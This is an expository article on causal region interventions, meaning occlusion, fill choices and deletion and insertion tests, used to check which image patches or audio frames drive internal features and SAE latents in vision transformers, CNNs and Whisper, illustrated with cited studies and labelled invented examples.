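# Causal region interventions for testing image and audio feature attributions

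## What it means for a feature to depend on a region

A causal region intervention is an experiment on a vision or audio model. A researcher changes one part of the input, such as a patch of a photograph or half a second of a recording, runs the model again, and compares the activity of something inside the model before and after. The researcher can cover the part, fill it with generated content, drop it from the model's internal sequence, or replace it with material from another image or recording.

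The more common way to explain an internal feature is to collect the inputs on which it is most active and look at where in them it is strongest. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used this method on the image model CLIP and found a feature that fires on car accidents, plane crashes and cartoon crashes. Such a collection shows where a feature was active but does not establish what made it active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe features whose most active patch lies well away from the content that drives them.

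### Patch tokens

A vision transformer handles an image as a sequence of vectors. The design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of side P, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these values into a vector of fixed width, the patch token, and the model adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The model also puts one more vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, and the classifier takes the final state of this token as input.

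Up to this point every patch token depends on its own square alone. That ends at the first attention layer, where each token produces three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. For token i, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token j, and a softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. Token i then receives the weighted sum of all the values:

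$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, u_j$$

q, k and u are the query, key and value vectors, and D_h is their width. Several of these "heads" run in parallel, the layer adds their combined output to the token, and a small network then processes each token separately. The Base model repeats this twelve times. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend across most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others stay local, and that the average attention distance increases with depth. Editing a single patch can therefore change every vector in the sequence, and a feature measured at one token may depend on a region on the opposite side of the image.

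### Audio frames

Audio encoders produce a similar sequence of vectors through different steps. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes one example, OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper. The model takes 30 seconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second and computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands. Each column of the table covers a 25-millisecond window, and a new window starts every 10 milliseconds. Two small convolutions follow, each combining three neighbouring columns, and the second keeps only every other position. The result is 1,500 vectors, one every 20 milliseconds. These are the audio frames, which transformer layers then mix by attention, as they do patch tokens.

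Unlike image patches, audio frames overlap before any attention takes place. The two convolutions together span five spectrogram columns, so each frame covers 25 + 4 × 10 = 65 milliseconds of sound. *Stride-k Subsampling* (Cho, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives the same figure. Silencing 100 milliseconds of a recording therefore alters about eight frames, though only five fit in the interval. Before attention, an edit that covers exactly one image patch alters only that patch's token.

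The overlap also means that part of a frame's content survives in its neighbours. When Cho and colleagues kept only every second frame after the convolutions, the largest Whisper model's word error rate on clean read speech rose only from 4.31 to 4.63 percent. When they kept every third frame, and the overlap between the remaining ones shrank from about 62 percent of the sound to about 8 percent, the error rate rose to 16.20 percent. They measured transcription errors and no internal feature, but their results suggest that removing a single frame is a poor way to remove the sound it covers.

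### Features and SAE latents

A feature here is a single number read from inside a model, such as the output of one neuron or one channel of a convolutional network. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work uses features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vectors as sums of a few active directions out of many. Each direction is a candidate feature, also called a latent.

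The computation is short. Take the activation vector h at one token, of width d. The SAE has n latents, with n much larger than d, and in the version that Stevens and colleagues use, the value of latent k is

$$z_k = \max\bigl(0,\; w_k \cdot (h - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_k\bigr)$$

where w_k is a learned direction and the two b terms are learned offsets. A decoder then rebuilds h from the latents. Training penalises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a term that grows with the total activity of the latents, so most of them sit at zero on any given token. For CLIP, Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents.

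In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper and of HuBERT, a speech model that learns without transcripts. Instead of the cut at zero, they used Batch-Top-k, which keeps only the strongest latents, 50 per frame in their setting. If such a rule ranks latents against each other at test time, an edit can push one latent to zero just by raising others.

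Because a latent's activation is cut off at zero, it drops by only 0.1 when the weighted sum falls from 0.1 to −5, and it cannot drop at all if it is already zero.

### The region effect

An SAE gives one value of latent k for every patch token or audio frame. To speak of "the" activation of a feature on an input, a researcher has to choose a readout: either the token or frame at which to measure, or a rule such as the maximum or the mean that combines them all. Write a_k(x) for the activation of feature k on input x under that readout. Let R be the region under test and v the fill, meaning whatever goes in R's place. The region effect is

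$$\Delta_k(x; R, v) = a_k(x) - a_k(x_{R \leftarrow v})$$

A positive value means that removing the region lowered the feature's activation. A negative value means that the activation rose, either because the region had been suppressing it or because the fill excites the feature. Dividing by a_k(x) gives the normalised effect, which is the share of the original activation that disappeared. This share cannot exceed 1 for a latent that cannot go below zero. It is unstable when the original activation is close to zero, and undefined at zero.

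The subtraction is one of many removal-based explanation methods. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing methods of this kind differ only in how they remove content, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results. All 26 measure a prediction or a loss, whereas the region effect measures an internal feature. It still depends on the same kinds of choices, so a reported value means little until R, v and the readout are known.

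The size of the region alone can change the picture, as Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, shows with measurements on SAE latents themselves. The model was a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, fine-tuned to classify aircraft. Sharma picked eight interpretable latents, took the fifty patches on which each was strongest, blurred the patch, and read the latent at that same location. The average drop was 0.310. Blurring the surrounding 3 × 3 block gave 1.578. The increase was far from uniform. A latent for landing gear went from 0.832 to 1.807, roughly double, while one for the windows of business jets went from 0.132 to 1.625, twelve times as much. Judged by single patches, the window latent depends on its region least of the eight; judged by blocks, it comes third. (The paper tabulates the original activations only on a rescaled axis, so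 its figures do not convert into shares.)

The fill matters just as much. If a feature responds to night sky, replacing a patch of sky with black may barely change its activation, while replacing it with white may greatly reduce it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of sensitivity on class predictions in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They ran LIME, a method that ranks image regions by switching them off in many combinations, with eight different fill colours. For a standard convolutional network, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than random rankings would. One response is to average over many fills. Covert and colleagues argue that these should be drawn from the contents that could plausibly occupy the region given the rest of the input, because only this way of removing a region is consistent with the axioms of probability. The fill can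 also replace internal activations instead of pixels, as in activation patching, where v consists of activations copied from a run on another input.

The measured effect depends on how the feature is read out. Suppose a feature fires on both ears of a dog and one ear is covered. The effect is large at that ear's token, but it may be close to zero in the maximum over all tokens, because the other ear still supplies the maximum. Averaging over tokens dilutes the effect, so a drop of 8.0 at one of 196 tokens lowers the mean by only 0.04. Published work uses different readouts. Sharma reads at a fixed location, while Aparin and colleagues analyse audio latents both frame by frame and by their maximum over a recording.

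### Whether the region is needed, and whether it is enough

Removing a region tests whether it is necessary for the feature, while placing it alone in an otherwise neutral input tests whether it is sufficient. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, formally define both properties for class labels. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier keeps its original label when everything else is masked. It is necessary if masking that set, and nothing else, changes the label. In both cases, they look for the smallest such set.

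An internal feature's activation is graded, whereas a label either changes or stays the same, so the two tests return amounts. In an invented example, a feature has an activation of 8.0 on a photograph. The activation falls to 2.0 when the region is replaced with grey, and it is 5.0 when the region appears alone on a grey canvas. The plain grey canvas gives 0.0.

| Invented activations | Rest of image present | Rest of image grey |
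|---|---|---|
| Region present | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Region grey | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The region effect, which is the drop when the region is removed, is 6.0, or 0.75 of the original 8.0. The region alone recovers 5.0, or 0.625. The region alone (5.0) and the rest alone (2.0) add up to 7.0, so the remaining 1.0 appears only when both are present. The Shapley value, which Covert and colleagues found to be the most popular summary among the methods they compared, averages the region's contribution with and without its surroundings and gives 5.5. The grey canvas needs a separate run because its score must be subtracted to find what the region alone adds. If the canvas had scored 3.0, the region alone would have added only 2.0.

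Deciding from such amounts whether a feature depends on a region requires a threshold. *Regional Explanations* distinguishes causes that are sufficient but not necessary, necessary but not sufficient, or both sufficient and necessary. Its "regions" are sets of possible inputs and outputs rather than parts of an image or audio clip, but the same distinctions apply if the output of interest is "activation above some level".

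With the invented numbers, the same four runs can place the region in any of the three categories from *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026), depending on the threshold for "firing". If firing means more than 4.0, the region is both necessary and sufficient. At a threshold of 6.0 it is necessary but insufficient, and at 1.0 it is sufficient but unnecessary.

The tests' results differ most when a feature combines evidence. Han and colleagues describe a "roaring face" latent that requires eyes and nose along with the open mouth. Removing the mouth could stop such a feature from activating, while the mouth alone would not activate it. The dog with two ears is the opposite case, because either ear is enough and so neither is needed. Han and colleagues also ran the insertion test, a gradual form of the second test, on SAE latents. They started from a blank image,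 added patches in order of estimated importance, and tracked how fast the latent's activation returned.

A region that is sufficient on its own may stop being sufficient when some of its surroundings are restored. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a small set of pixels was sufficient for the label "ladybug", but restoring at most twenty more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "newt". The label for the full photograph was again "ladybug".

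### Every fill is an input

Every edit that removes a region's content also puts something in its place, but the discussion so far has assumed that it only removes. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the removed pixels must be replaced, for example with black, grey, noise or blur. These replacements are image content too, and Jain and colleagues found no clear justification for treating any of them as absence. When they blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, a ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, apparently because of the mask's pattern. Silencing audio has the same problem. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to label segments without speech as such, so the model has a learned response to a silent recording.

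An edit can change a feature because it removes the region's content or because the edited input looks unlike the training data. The second kind of change is an out-of-distribution artifact. The region effect includes both, and a single subtraction cannot separate them, so studies add control edits such as Sharma's blurs of randomly chosen patches. Artifacts are usually a bigger problem when the region is shown alone than when it is removed. If the region is one patch of 196, removing it replaces one patch, while showing it alone replaces 195. A weak response to an isolated region is therefore poor evidence that the region is not enough to activate the feature.

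Blacking out patches can also bias vision transformers. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show one that correctly labels a brain scan "tumor" but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant patches, even though the tumour is still visible. They reduced this bias by fitting a small linear correction to the model's class scores. The correction doesn't change any internal activations, so it doesn't help a researcher who is measuring a feature.

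## Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

Before editing an image, a researcher has to choose a region. In a vision transformer, the patch where the feature's activation is highest can be the wrong choice, because attention has already moved information between tokens by the time the researcher reads the feature.

A simplified layer with a single attention head shows how this happens. Leaving out normalisation, token i comes out of the layer as its old vector h_i plus the weighted sum of the values, and a latent with direction w reads

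$$w \cdot h_i' = w \cdot h_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w \cdot u_j)$$

Suppose one patch shows bare floor and another shows a pill. Both tokens start with a score of 0 on w, but the pill's value vector scores 10. If the floor token attends to the pill with weight 0.6, the feature's activation at the floor is 6.0. If the pill token attends to itself with a weight of only 0.1, the activation at the pill is 1.0. The activation is highest at the floor, but erasing the pill would remove it. Erasing the floor patch might also lower it, because the floor's content produced the query that selected the pill.

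In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured such mixing in classifiers that explain their decisions part by part. These models read a score for each part, such as a bird's wing, from the tokens at that part's location. On 200 bird photographs, they erased each part's pixels and read its score again. In five existing classifiers, 62 to 108 percent of the evidence remained, depending on the model and on what filled the erased area. With a mean-colour fill, their own classifier, which encodes every part separately, kept 5.9 percent, while a version of it with full attention kept 86.0 percent. The scores are evidence for a class, not SAE latents, but the comparison suggests that attention causes the mixing.

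### Tracing an activation back to the image

Han and colleagues looked for the same separation in SAE latents. They trained one SAE per layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, a 24-layer version of CLIP's image encoder, each on 500 million image patches from ImageNet. They then used AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation, to trace single latent activations back through the SAE encoder and the transformer to the input image. The method starts with the latent's activation and, at each step back, divides a unit's score among its inputs, roughly according to what each contributed, with special rules for attention. The scores that reach the image form a map over the patches, which Han and colleagues call the feature's effective receptive field.

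One of their latents, labelled "Despair", peaks on a patch of background floor, but its map highlights spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Han and colleagues add that the latent fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. They call such features non-localized because the most active patches are scattered over the image or lie away from the content that gives the feature its meaning.

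To estimate how common these features are, they inspected the first 100 latents of each layer by hand and flagged those whose most active patches did not match the map. They found few before layer 9, and all of those were features of the class token, which has no position in the image. The share peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22.

That figure is rough. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling was subjective, and even with perfect labels, 14 cases in 100 would be compatible with a true share of roughly 8 to 22 percent. The first 100 latents may also be atypical, because the SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size and tend to put broad features in the smallest. The relevance map served as the standard for what actually drove a latent, so any error in the map carries over into the count.

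*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, describes a layer-22 latent labeled "three". Its most active patches seem arbitrary, but its maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. If the label is right, the feature depends on how many things there are in the first two images, so no single patch could make it fire.

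### A relevance map is a hypothesis

A gradient gives the slope of the activation at the original image, so it predicts the effect of a very small change but may not predict the effect of removing a whole region. Relevance propagation depends on rules for dividing up credit, and different rules produce different maps. Neither method runs the model on an image without the region, so each only proposes which region matters, and an intervention can show that proposal to be wrong.

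Explanations of this kind often fail the test. Tomczyk and colleagues compared the contribution that each part-based classifier credited to a part with the change in its prediction when they removed that part. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.11 and 0.34 in the five existing classifiers and 0.94 in the classifier that encodes parts separately.

Stevens and colleagues similarly argue that saliency maps for class predictions suggest explanations but offer no natural way to test them. They instead suppress an SAE feature and see how the model's output changes. A region intervention tests an earlier step, from the image to the feature.

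Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, tested that link directly. They trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three latents most important to classification was active across much of the image but not on the animal. It looked like a background detector. To find out what it depended on, they covered random parts of the image and recorded the latent each time, a procedure that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018) for class scores. The importance of patch i is the average activation over all the masks m that leave it visible:

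$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_m\left[a_k(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\right]$$

With 8,000 masked runs per map, the animal came out as the most important region. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features because they fire outside the object but stop firing when it is removed. This test is better evidence than a relevance map alone because it measures the feature's own response to edited images. Masking introduces artifacts, but the masks cover every patch about equally often, so an artifact that did not depend on position would shift all the scores together rather than single out the animal.

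### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers usually check a whole map with deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed in their 2018 paper for class probabilities. Applied to an internal feature, the procedure is as follows:

1. Rank the patches from most to least important according to the map.
2. For deletion, start with the full image and remove the patches in that order. For insertion, start with a blank or blurred canvas and add them in that order.
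3. Run the model after every step and record the feature's activation.
4. Plot the activation against the fraction of patches changed and compute the area under the curve.

With N patches, and c_m for the activation after m steps, the area as a share of the original activation is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N\,a_k(x)} \sum_{m=1}^{N} \frac{c_{m-1} + c_m}{2}$$

When a ranking is good, the activation falls early during deletion, so the area under the curve is small, and returns early during insertion, so the area is large.

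Suppose a hypothetical feature for drinking fires only when an image contains both a cup and a mouth, but its activation peaks on the wall behind them. If the image has four regions, a relevance map ranks them cup, mouth, table, wall. Ranking them by activation gives the reverse order.

| Invented activations after each step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, relevance order | 0.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.69 |
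| Insertion, activation order | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.16 |
| Deletion, relevance order | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.16 |
| Deletion, activation order | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.69 |

The relevance map does better on both tests here, but the areas depend only on the order of the patches, as Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) pointed out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. A map that scores the cup at 0.9 and the mouth at 0.1 gets the same result as one that scores them at 0.51 and 0.49, provided the other two regions keep their ranks. A good area therefore does not show how much each region contributes.

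A newer variant runs the deletion test in both directions. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) zeroes the 196 patches of an image one at a time, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important, and takes the difference between the areas under the two score curves. On ImageNet, the paper's own map method gave areas of 0.165 and 0.548, a difference of 0.38. These were class scores, but the design would also suit features. Both runs have the same number of zeroed patches at every step, so the subtraction cancels part of the damage that zeroing does regardless of content.

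### What the insertion test on SAE latents leaves open

In their insertion test, Han and colleagues compared the activation ranking with rankings from four attribution methods: AttnLRP, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients. AttnLRP recovered the latents' activation fastest. It clearly beat the activation ranking across the layers and gave a modest improvement even for localized features. The relevance map is therefore a better general guide than the location of the peak to which patches can produce an activation.

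This is an average over images and features, so it does not show what activates any particular latent. For "Despair", the evidence that pills drive the activation is the map and a set of example images. Han and colleagues claim that the pills and the face must both be present, but they do not report removing either one and measuring the latent again, which could test this. Kim and colleagues are more careful in the follow-up. They call the insertion test a proxy for sufficiency, say that they do not claim formal causal identification, and rename the method from "Causal Feature Explanation" to "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation".

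Starting from a blank canvas is also a problem because the early steps, where a good ranking gains its advantage, use the images furthest from the training data. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured this for class scores. Insertion accumulated 80 percent of its total score on images far outside the training distribution, while deletion accumulated 80 percent of its score on images still within it. The classifier also predicted classes confidently from most of the fills alone, which is another reason to measure the blank canvas separately.

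A recovered activation may also arise in a different way from the original one. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised masks for a high insertion score on convolutional networks, then disabled the internal channels that had supported the prediction on the unedited image. The masks kept between 79 and 82 percent of their insertion score, so most of the score did not depend on those channels. The experiment concerned class predictions and masks built to exploit the test, and ordinary relevance maps may do better. Still, it shows that recovering a score is weak evidence that the network computed it in the same way.

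Blank canvases also lack anything that would suppress the feature. Kim and colleagues saw the effect of missing suppression in a related test on ResNet-50, where they inserted concept vectors from one layer and measured a concept in a later one. The measured value sometimes rose above its level with all the vectors present, then fell as they restored the vectors with negative contributions. Their image maps for transformers can hide such suppression because the maps reduce each patch's relevance to the length of a vector, which cannot be negative, so a patch that strongly lowers the feature may rank as high as one that raises it.

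Sometimes no region of the image contains the cause of a feature's activation. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study neurons that are more active when something is absent. Such a neuron needs only a source of positive input and a negative weight from a unit that detects the absent thing. For example, a classifier can treat the absence of another breed's snout as evidence for an Irish setter. Removing regions from a setter photograph will not reveal this, because the other breed's snout is not in it. Hesse and colleagues look at images that contain the suppressing content, or search for inputs that minimize the neuron's value before the cut-off at zero is applied. The corresponding region intervention is to add the suppressing content and check whether the activation falls.

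### When either of two regions is enough

As with the dog's two ears, redundancy can hide a real cause from a removal test even when the fill is perfect. Suppose a feature equals the larger of two numbers, one for each eye in a face, and the eyes are identical:

$$a = \max(e_{\text{left}}, e_{\text{right}}), \qquad e_{\text{left}} = e_{\text{right}} = 8.0$$

A removed eye contributes zero. Removing either eye alone leaves the activation at 8.0, so the region effect is zero. Removing both gives the full effect of 8.0. Although the feature depends only on eyes, a researcher who tested each patch separately would conclude that neither eye matters.

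Gradients fail in a different way. If the left eye scores 8.0 and the right 7.9, the gradient with respect to the right eye is zero, so the map attributes the whole activation to the left. This map would score well on an insertion test, because adding the left eye first restores the whole activation in one step. But removing the left eye lowers the activation by only 0.1. Both results are correct, because the left eye is sufficient for the full activation but almost entirely unnecessary when the right eye is present.

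Random masking handles this case better because it removes many patches at once. In the example with identical eyes, suppose each mask keeps each patch with probability one half. The activation is 8.0 whenever the left eye is visible. When a given background patch is visible, both eyes are still hidden a quarter of the time, so the average activation is 6.0. The eyes therefore score higher than the background, even though removing either eye alone has no effect.

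Features that need several things at once cause the opposite error. In the drinking example, the feature's activation starts at 8.0. Removing the cup lowers it by 7.0, and removing the mouth lowers it by 6.0. These drops add up to 13.0, more than the original activation, so the effect of removing one region cannot be read as that region's share of the total.

If removing a single patch has a large effect, the feature depends on what was removed, unless an artifact of the edit caused the change. A small effect shows very little until the researcher has also removed anything that could substitute for the patch. The substitute can be in another object or in the same one. A pile of pills may cover ten patches, for example, and any nine of them may be enough to activate the feature. Testing every combination is impractical because 196 patches form 19,110 pairs and more than 1.2 million triples,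 but the map and the example images can suggest which patches belong together. For "Despair", the researcher would remove all the pills in one edit, the whole face in another, and both in a third.

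## Covering part of an image

The simplest way to remove the pills from that photograph is to paint over them. A researcher who does not know which region matters can find candidates by covering one small square of the image at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced this method, the sliding occluder, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, using a grey square.

### The sliding occluder

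For an internal feature, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the feature and its readout, run the model on the original image and record the activation.
2. Choose the side p of the square, the fill v, and the stride s, which is the number of pixels the square moves at each step.
3. Put the square in the top left corner, replace the pixels under it with the fill, run the model and record the activation.
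4. Move the square by s pixels and repeat, row by row, until it has passed over the whole image.
5. Subtract each activation from the original one, which gives one region effect per position.
6. Assemble the effects into a map.

The simplest map puts each effect at the centre of its square. A smoother one gives every pixel u the average effect of all the squares that covered it:

$$M(u) = \frac{1}{n(u)} \sum_{j:\,u \in R_j} \Delta_k(x; R_j, v)$$

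Here R_j is the j-th square and n(u) is the number of squares that cover pixel u. For an H × H pixel image, the search takes ((H − p)/s + 1)² runs in addition to the original one. Moving a 32-pixel square 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image takes 625 runs, and moving it one pixel at a time takes 37,249.

The map should keep the sign of each effect, because covering a region can raise the activation as well as lower it. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) reports a similar rise in a class score. Editing a box around a truck's rear bumper raised the classifier's probability for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

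In a vision transformer, the square's position on the patch grid also affects how many patch tokens it alters. With 16-pixel patches, a 16-pixel square alters one token when aligned with the grid but four when shifted half a patch both horizontally and vertically.

Zeiler and Fergus measured both an internal feature and a class score. For each test image, they picked the channel in layer 5 of their convolutional network that responded most strongly, summed its activation over all locations, and plotted the sum for each position of the grey square. They mapped the probability of the correct class the same way. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, both values fell when the square covered the dog's face. In a photograph of a car, the channel depended on some text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A map of class scores can therefore give the wrong region for a feature,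 so the many later studies of class scores provide only limited evidence about features.

They also tested whether covering the same part of different dogs changes the network's features in the same way. In five photographs, they covered an eye, the nose or a random part of the dog, and compared which features rose and which fell. In layer 5, the pattern varied less from dog to dog when they covered an eye or the nose (0.067 to 0.079 on their scale) than when they covered a random part (0.107). They used the same grey square each time, so the square alone does not explain the difference. In layer 7, the difference was smaller than the spread of the measurements.

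### How much of the image a unit uses

A unit in a convolutional network receives input only from a limited square of pixels, its theoretical receptive field, whose size is determined by the network's filters. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used a sliding occluder to measure how much of that square each unit actually uses. They compared two networks of the same design: Places-CNN, trained to classify scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries, and ImageNet-CNN, trained to classify objects.

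For each unit, they searched 200,000 images and kept those that activated it most. They covered part of each image with an 11 × 11 patch of randomised pixel values, moving the patch 3 pixels at a time to make about 5,000 occluded copies per image. The changes in the unit's activation formed a "discrepancy map" for that image. They then centred each map on the location where the unit had responded most strongly, and averaged the maps to get the unit's empirical receptive field.

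| Side of the receptive field, in pixels | pool1 | pool2 | conv3 | conv4 | pool5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 19 | 67 | 99 | 131 | 195 |
| Places-CNN, measured | 17.8 | 37.4 | 52.1 | 60.0 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet-CNN, measured | 17.9 | 36.7 | 51.1 | 60.4 | 70.3 |

In the first pooling layer, units used nearly all of the pixels available to them. In pool5, the last pooling layer, the average receptive field in Places-CNN was 72 pixels wide, with a standard deviation of 20 between units, and covered about 14 percent of the theoretical field's area. Field sizes were very similar in the two networks, although the networks were trained on different tasks.

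The pool5 figure may be too low. An 11-pixel patch covers very little of a bed or a painting, so a unit that can detect the object from what remains visible will barely respond to the edit. Centring the maps also assumes that the cause lies in roughly the same position relative to the unit's location in every image, which is reasonable for these networks. For a transformer feature such as "Despair", the pills would lie in a different direction in each photograph, and averaging the maps would leave only a faint, diffuse signal. Such features need a separate map for each image.

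Zhou and colleagues used the fields to cut out the relevant parts of each unit's top 60 images, and asked crowd workers to name what the cut-outs had in common. About 60 percent of the units in each layer got a name that fitted more than three quarters of their images, though the name is still a guess about what activates the unit.

### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

Someone who knows what causes a unit's activation should be able to predict which occlusion will reduce it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can do this after looking at the images that activate a unit most strongly. The study used 18 channels of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, and averaged each channel's activation over all locations.

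In each trial, participants saw two copies of an image that strongly activated the channel. Each copy had a 90 × 90 pixel square over it, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. One square was at the position that left the activation highest, and the other at the position that left it lowest. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. There were 50 participants in each group. One group saw no reference images, and the others saw nine for the channel. Depending on the group, these were natural photographs, synthetic images optimised to excite the channel, a mixture of the two, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch.

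People without references chose correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 66 to 68 percent for those who saw references of any kind. The blurred photographs showed participants where the important patch was in each reference image, but helped no more than the other references. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percent better than the crowd workers.

People who knew nothing about the channel could therefore have achieved more than half of the improvement over chance by following simple rules. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63 percent, as did always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area. Seeing the top-activating photographs added only about six or seven percentage points to the accuracy people could reach from the test image alone.

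This is strong evidence against inferring causes from such photographs, because the test was generous. It used the two most extreme of all possible square positions, so the difference in activation was as large as this kind of edit allows. But accuracy varied a lot. It tended to be higher where the two activations were further apart, and it was high for a few channels and below chance for one.

The edit itself may account for part of the difficulty. Choosing the position with the lowest activation also favours positions where the square itself suppresses the channel, which people could not predict from the image's content. As a check, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five most likely classes before and after the edit, and found agreement for 97.8 percent of the images. The squares therefore seem not to have disrupted classification, but a single channel could still have responded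 to their edges. The squares also had a fixed size and shape, and a 90-pixel square covers 16 percent of the image, too much to separate a dog's eye from its face. People might also do better with SAE latents, which tend to be easier to interpret than the ordinary channels used in the study.

Either way, a researcher who has a hypothesis from top-activating examples can test it on a given image by running the model once more.

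### Fills and their artifacts

The common fills all fit one formula. Let the mask m(u) be 1 where the image stays as it was and 0 where the fill replaces it:

$$x_{R \leftarrow v}(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,v(u)$$

The fill v(u) can be a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. Values of m between 0 and 1 mix the original with the fill and give the region a soft edge.

Black, white and grey erase the region's content completely, but they add a uniform square with sharp edges. Convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, as Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out, so a plain square can affect them in unpredictable ways. A feature for windows or screens might fire on it. Like the flatworm that became a crossword puzzle, a partly masked corgi becomes a doormat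 in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025). (A vision transformer can avoid the painted square by dropping the covered tokens.)

The fill's colour also matters, as with the patch of night sky, because a feature that detects black may fire on a black fill. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which measures model outputs rather than internal features, offers both black and white among its seven fills. Another fill rotates each pixel's hue to the complementary colour but preserves brightness, edges and texture. For a feature, this would separate dependence on colour from dependence on shape, though it has no effect on grey regions, which have no hue.

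The effect of covering a region with a mean colour depends on which mean is used. Tokas and colleagues used the average colour of ImageNet, a brownish grey. Zimmermann and colleagues used the average of the covered pixels, which keeps the region's overall colour, so a feature for yellow could still fire after a banana is covered. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that, as measured by class probabilities, filling each segment of an image with its own mean hid less information than filling all segments with one colour, whichever colour was used. More information remained as the segments became smaller, because small segments are often nearly uniform already.

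Grün and colleagues see Zhou's randomised pixels as an improvement on the grey square because noise breaks up the flat surface and is less likely to form a new shape. The fine grain can still activate a feature for texture, and the outline of the square remains. Tokas and colleagues draw their noise around zero and clip negative values, so about half the values are exactly zero and the patch is nearly black. Their "noise-then-blur" fill smooths the same noise over 20 pixels, which must produce an almost even, almost black patch, close to the plain black fill it was meant to improve on.

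Blurring a region avoids most sharp edges, but it largely preserves the region's average colour and mixes in content from just outside. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, write that a slight blur adds almost no artifacts but removes almost no information, while a very strong one turns the region into a flat colour. They chose a standard deviation of 14 pixels by blurring whole images until a ResNet-50 no longer classified any of them correctly. A researcher could calibrate the blur for a feature in a similar way, by widening it until the feature's activation falls to its level on a blank image, though this may never happen for a feature that responds to colour.

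The leak can change a study's conclusions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports deletion tests on maps of defects on silicon wafers, again with class scores. When the fill was zero, the value for background in these maps, the area under the deletion curve was 0.221 for one transformer's explanations and 0.440 for another's. With blur, the areas were 0.693 and 0.700, so the first model's lead almost vanished. One likely reason is that blurring a compact cluster of defects leaves part of it visible.

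Because many fills are imperfect, Tokas and colleagues choose one separately for each image. They pass the original and each edited version through SigLIP, a model that places images and text in the same vector space, and take the difference between the two vectors. They keep the fill whose difference vector is closest in direction to the text vector for the concept they want to hide. SigLIP is separate from the model under test, which helps because choosing the fill that lowered the tested feature most would favour fills whose artifacts suppress that feature.

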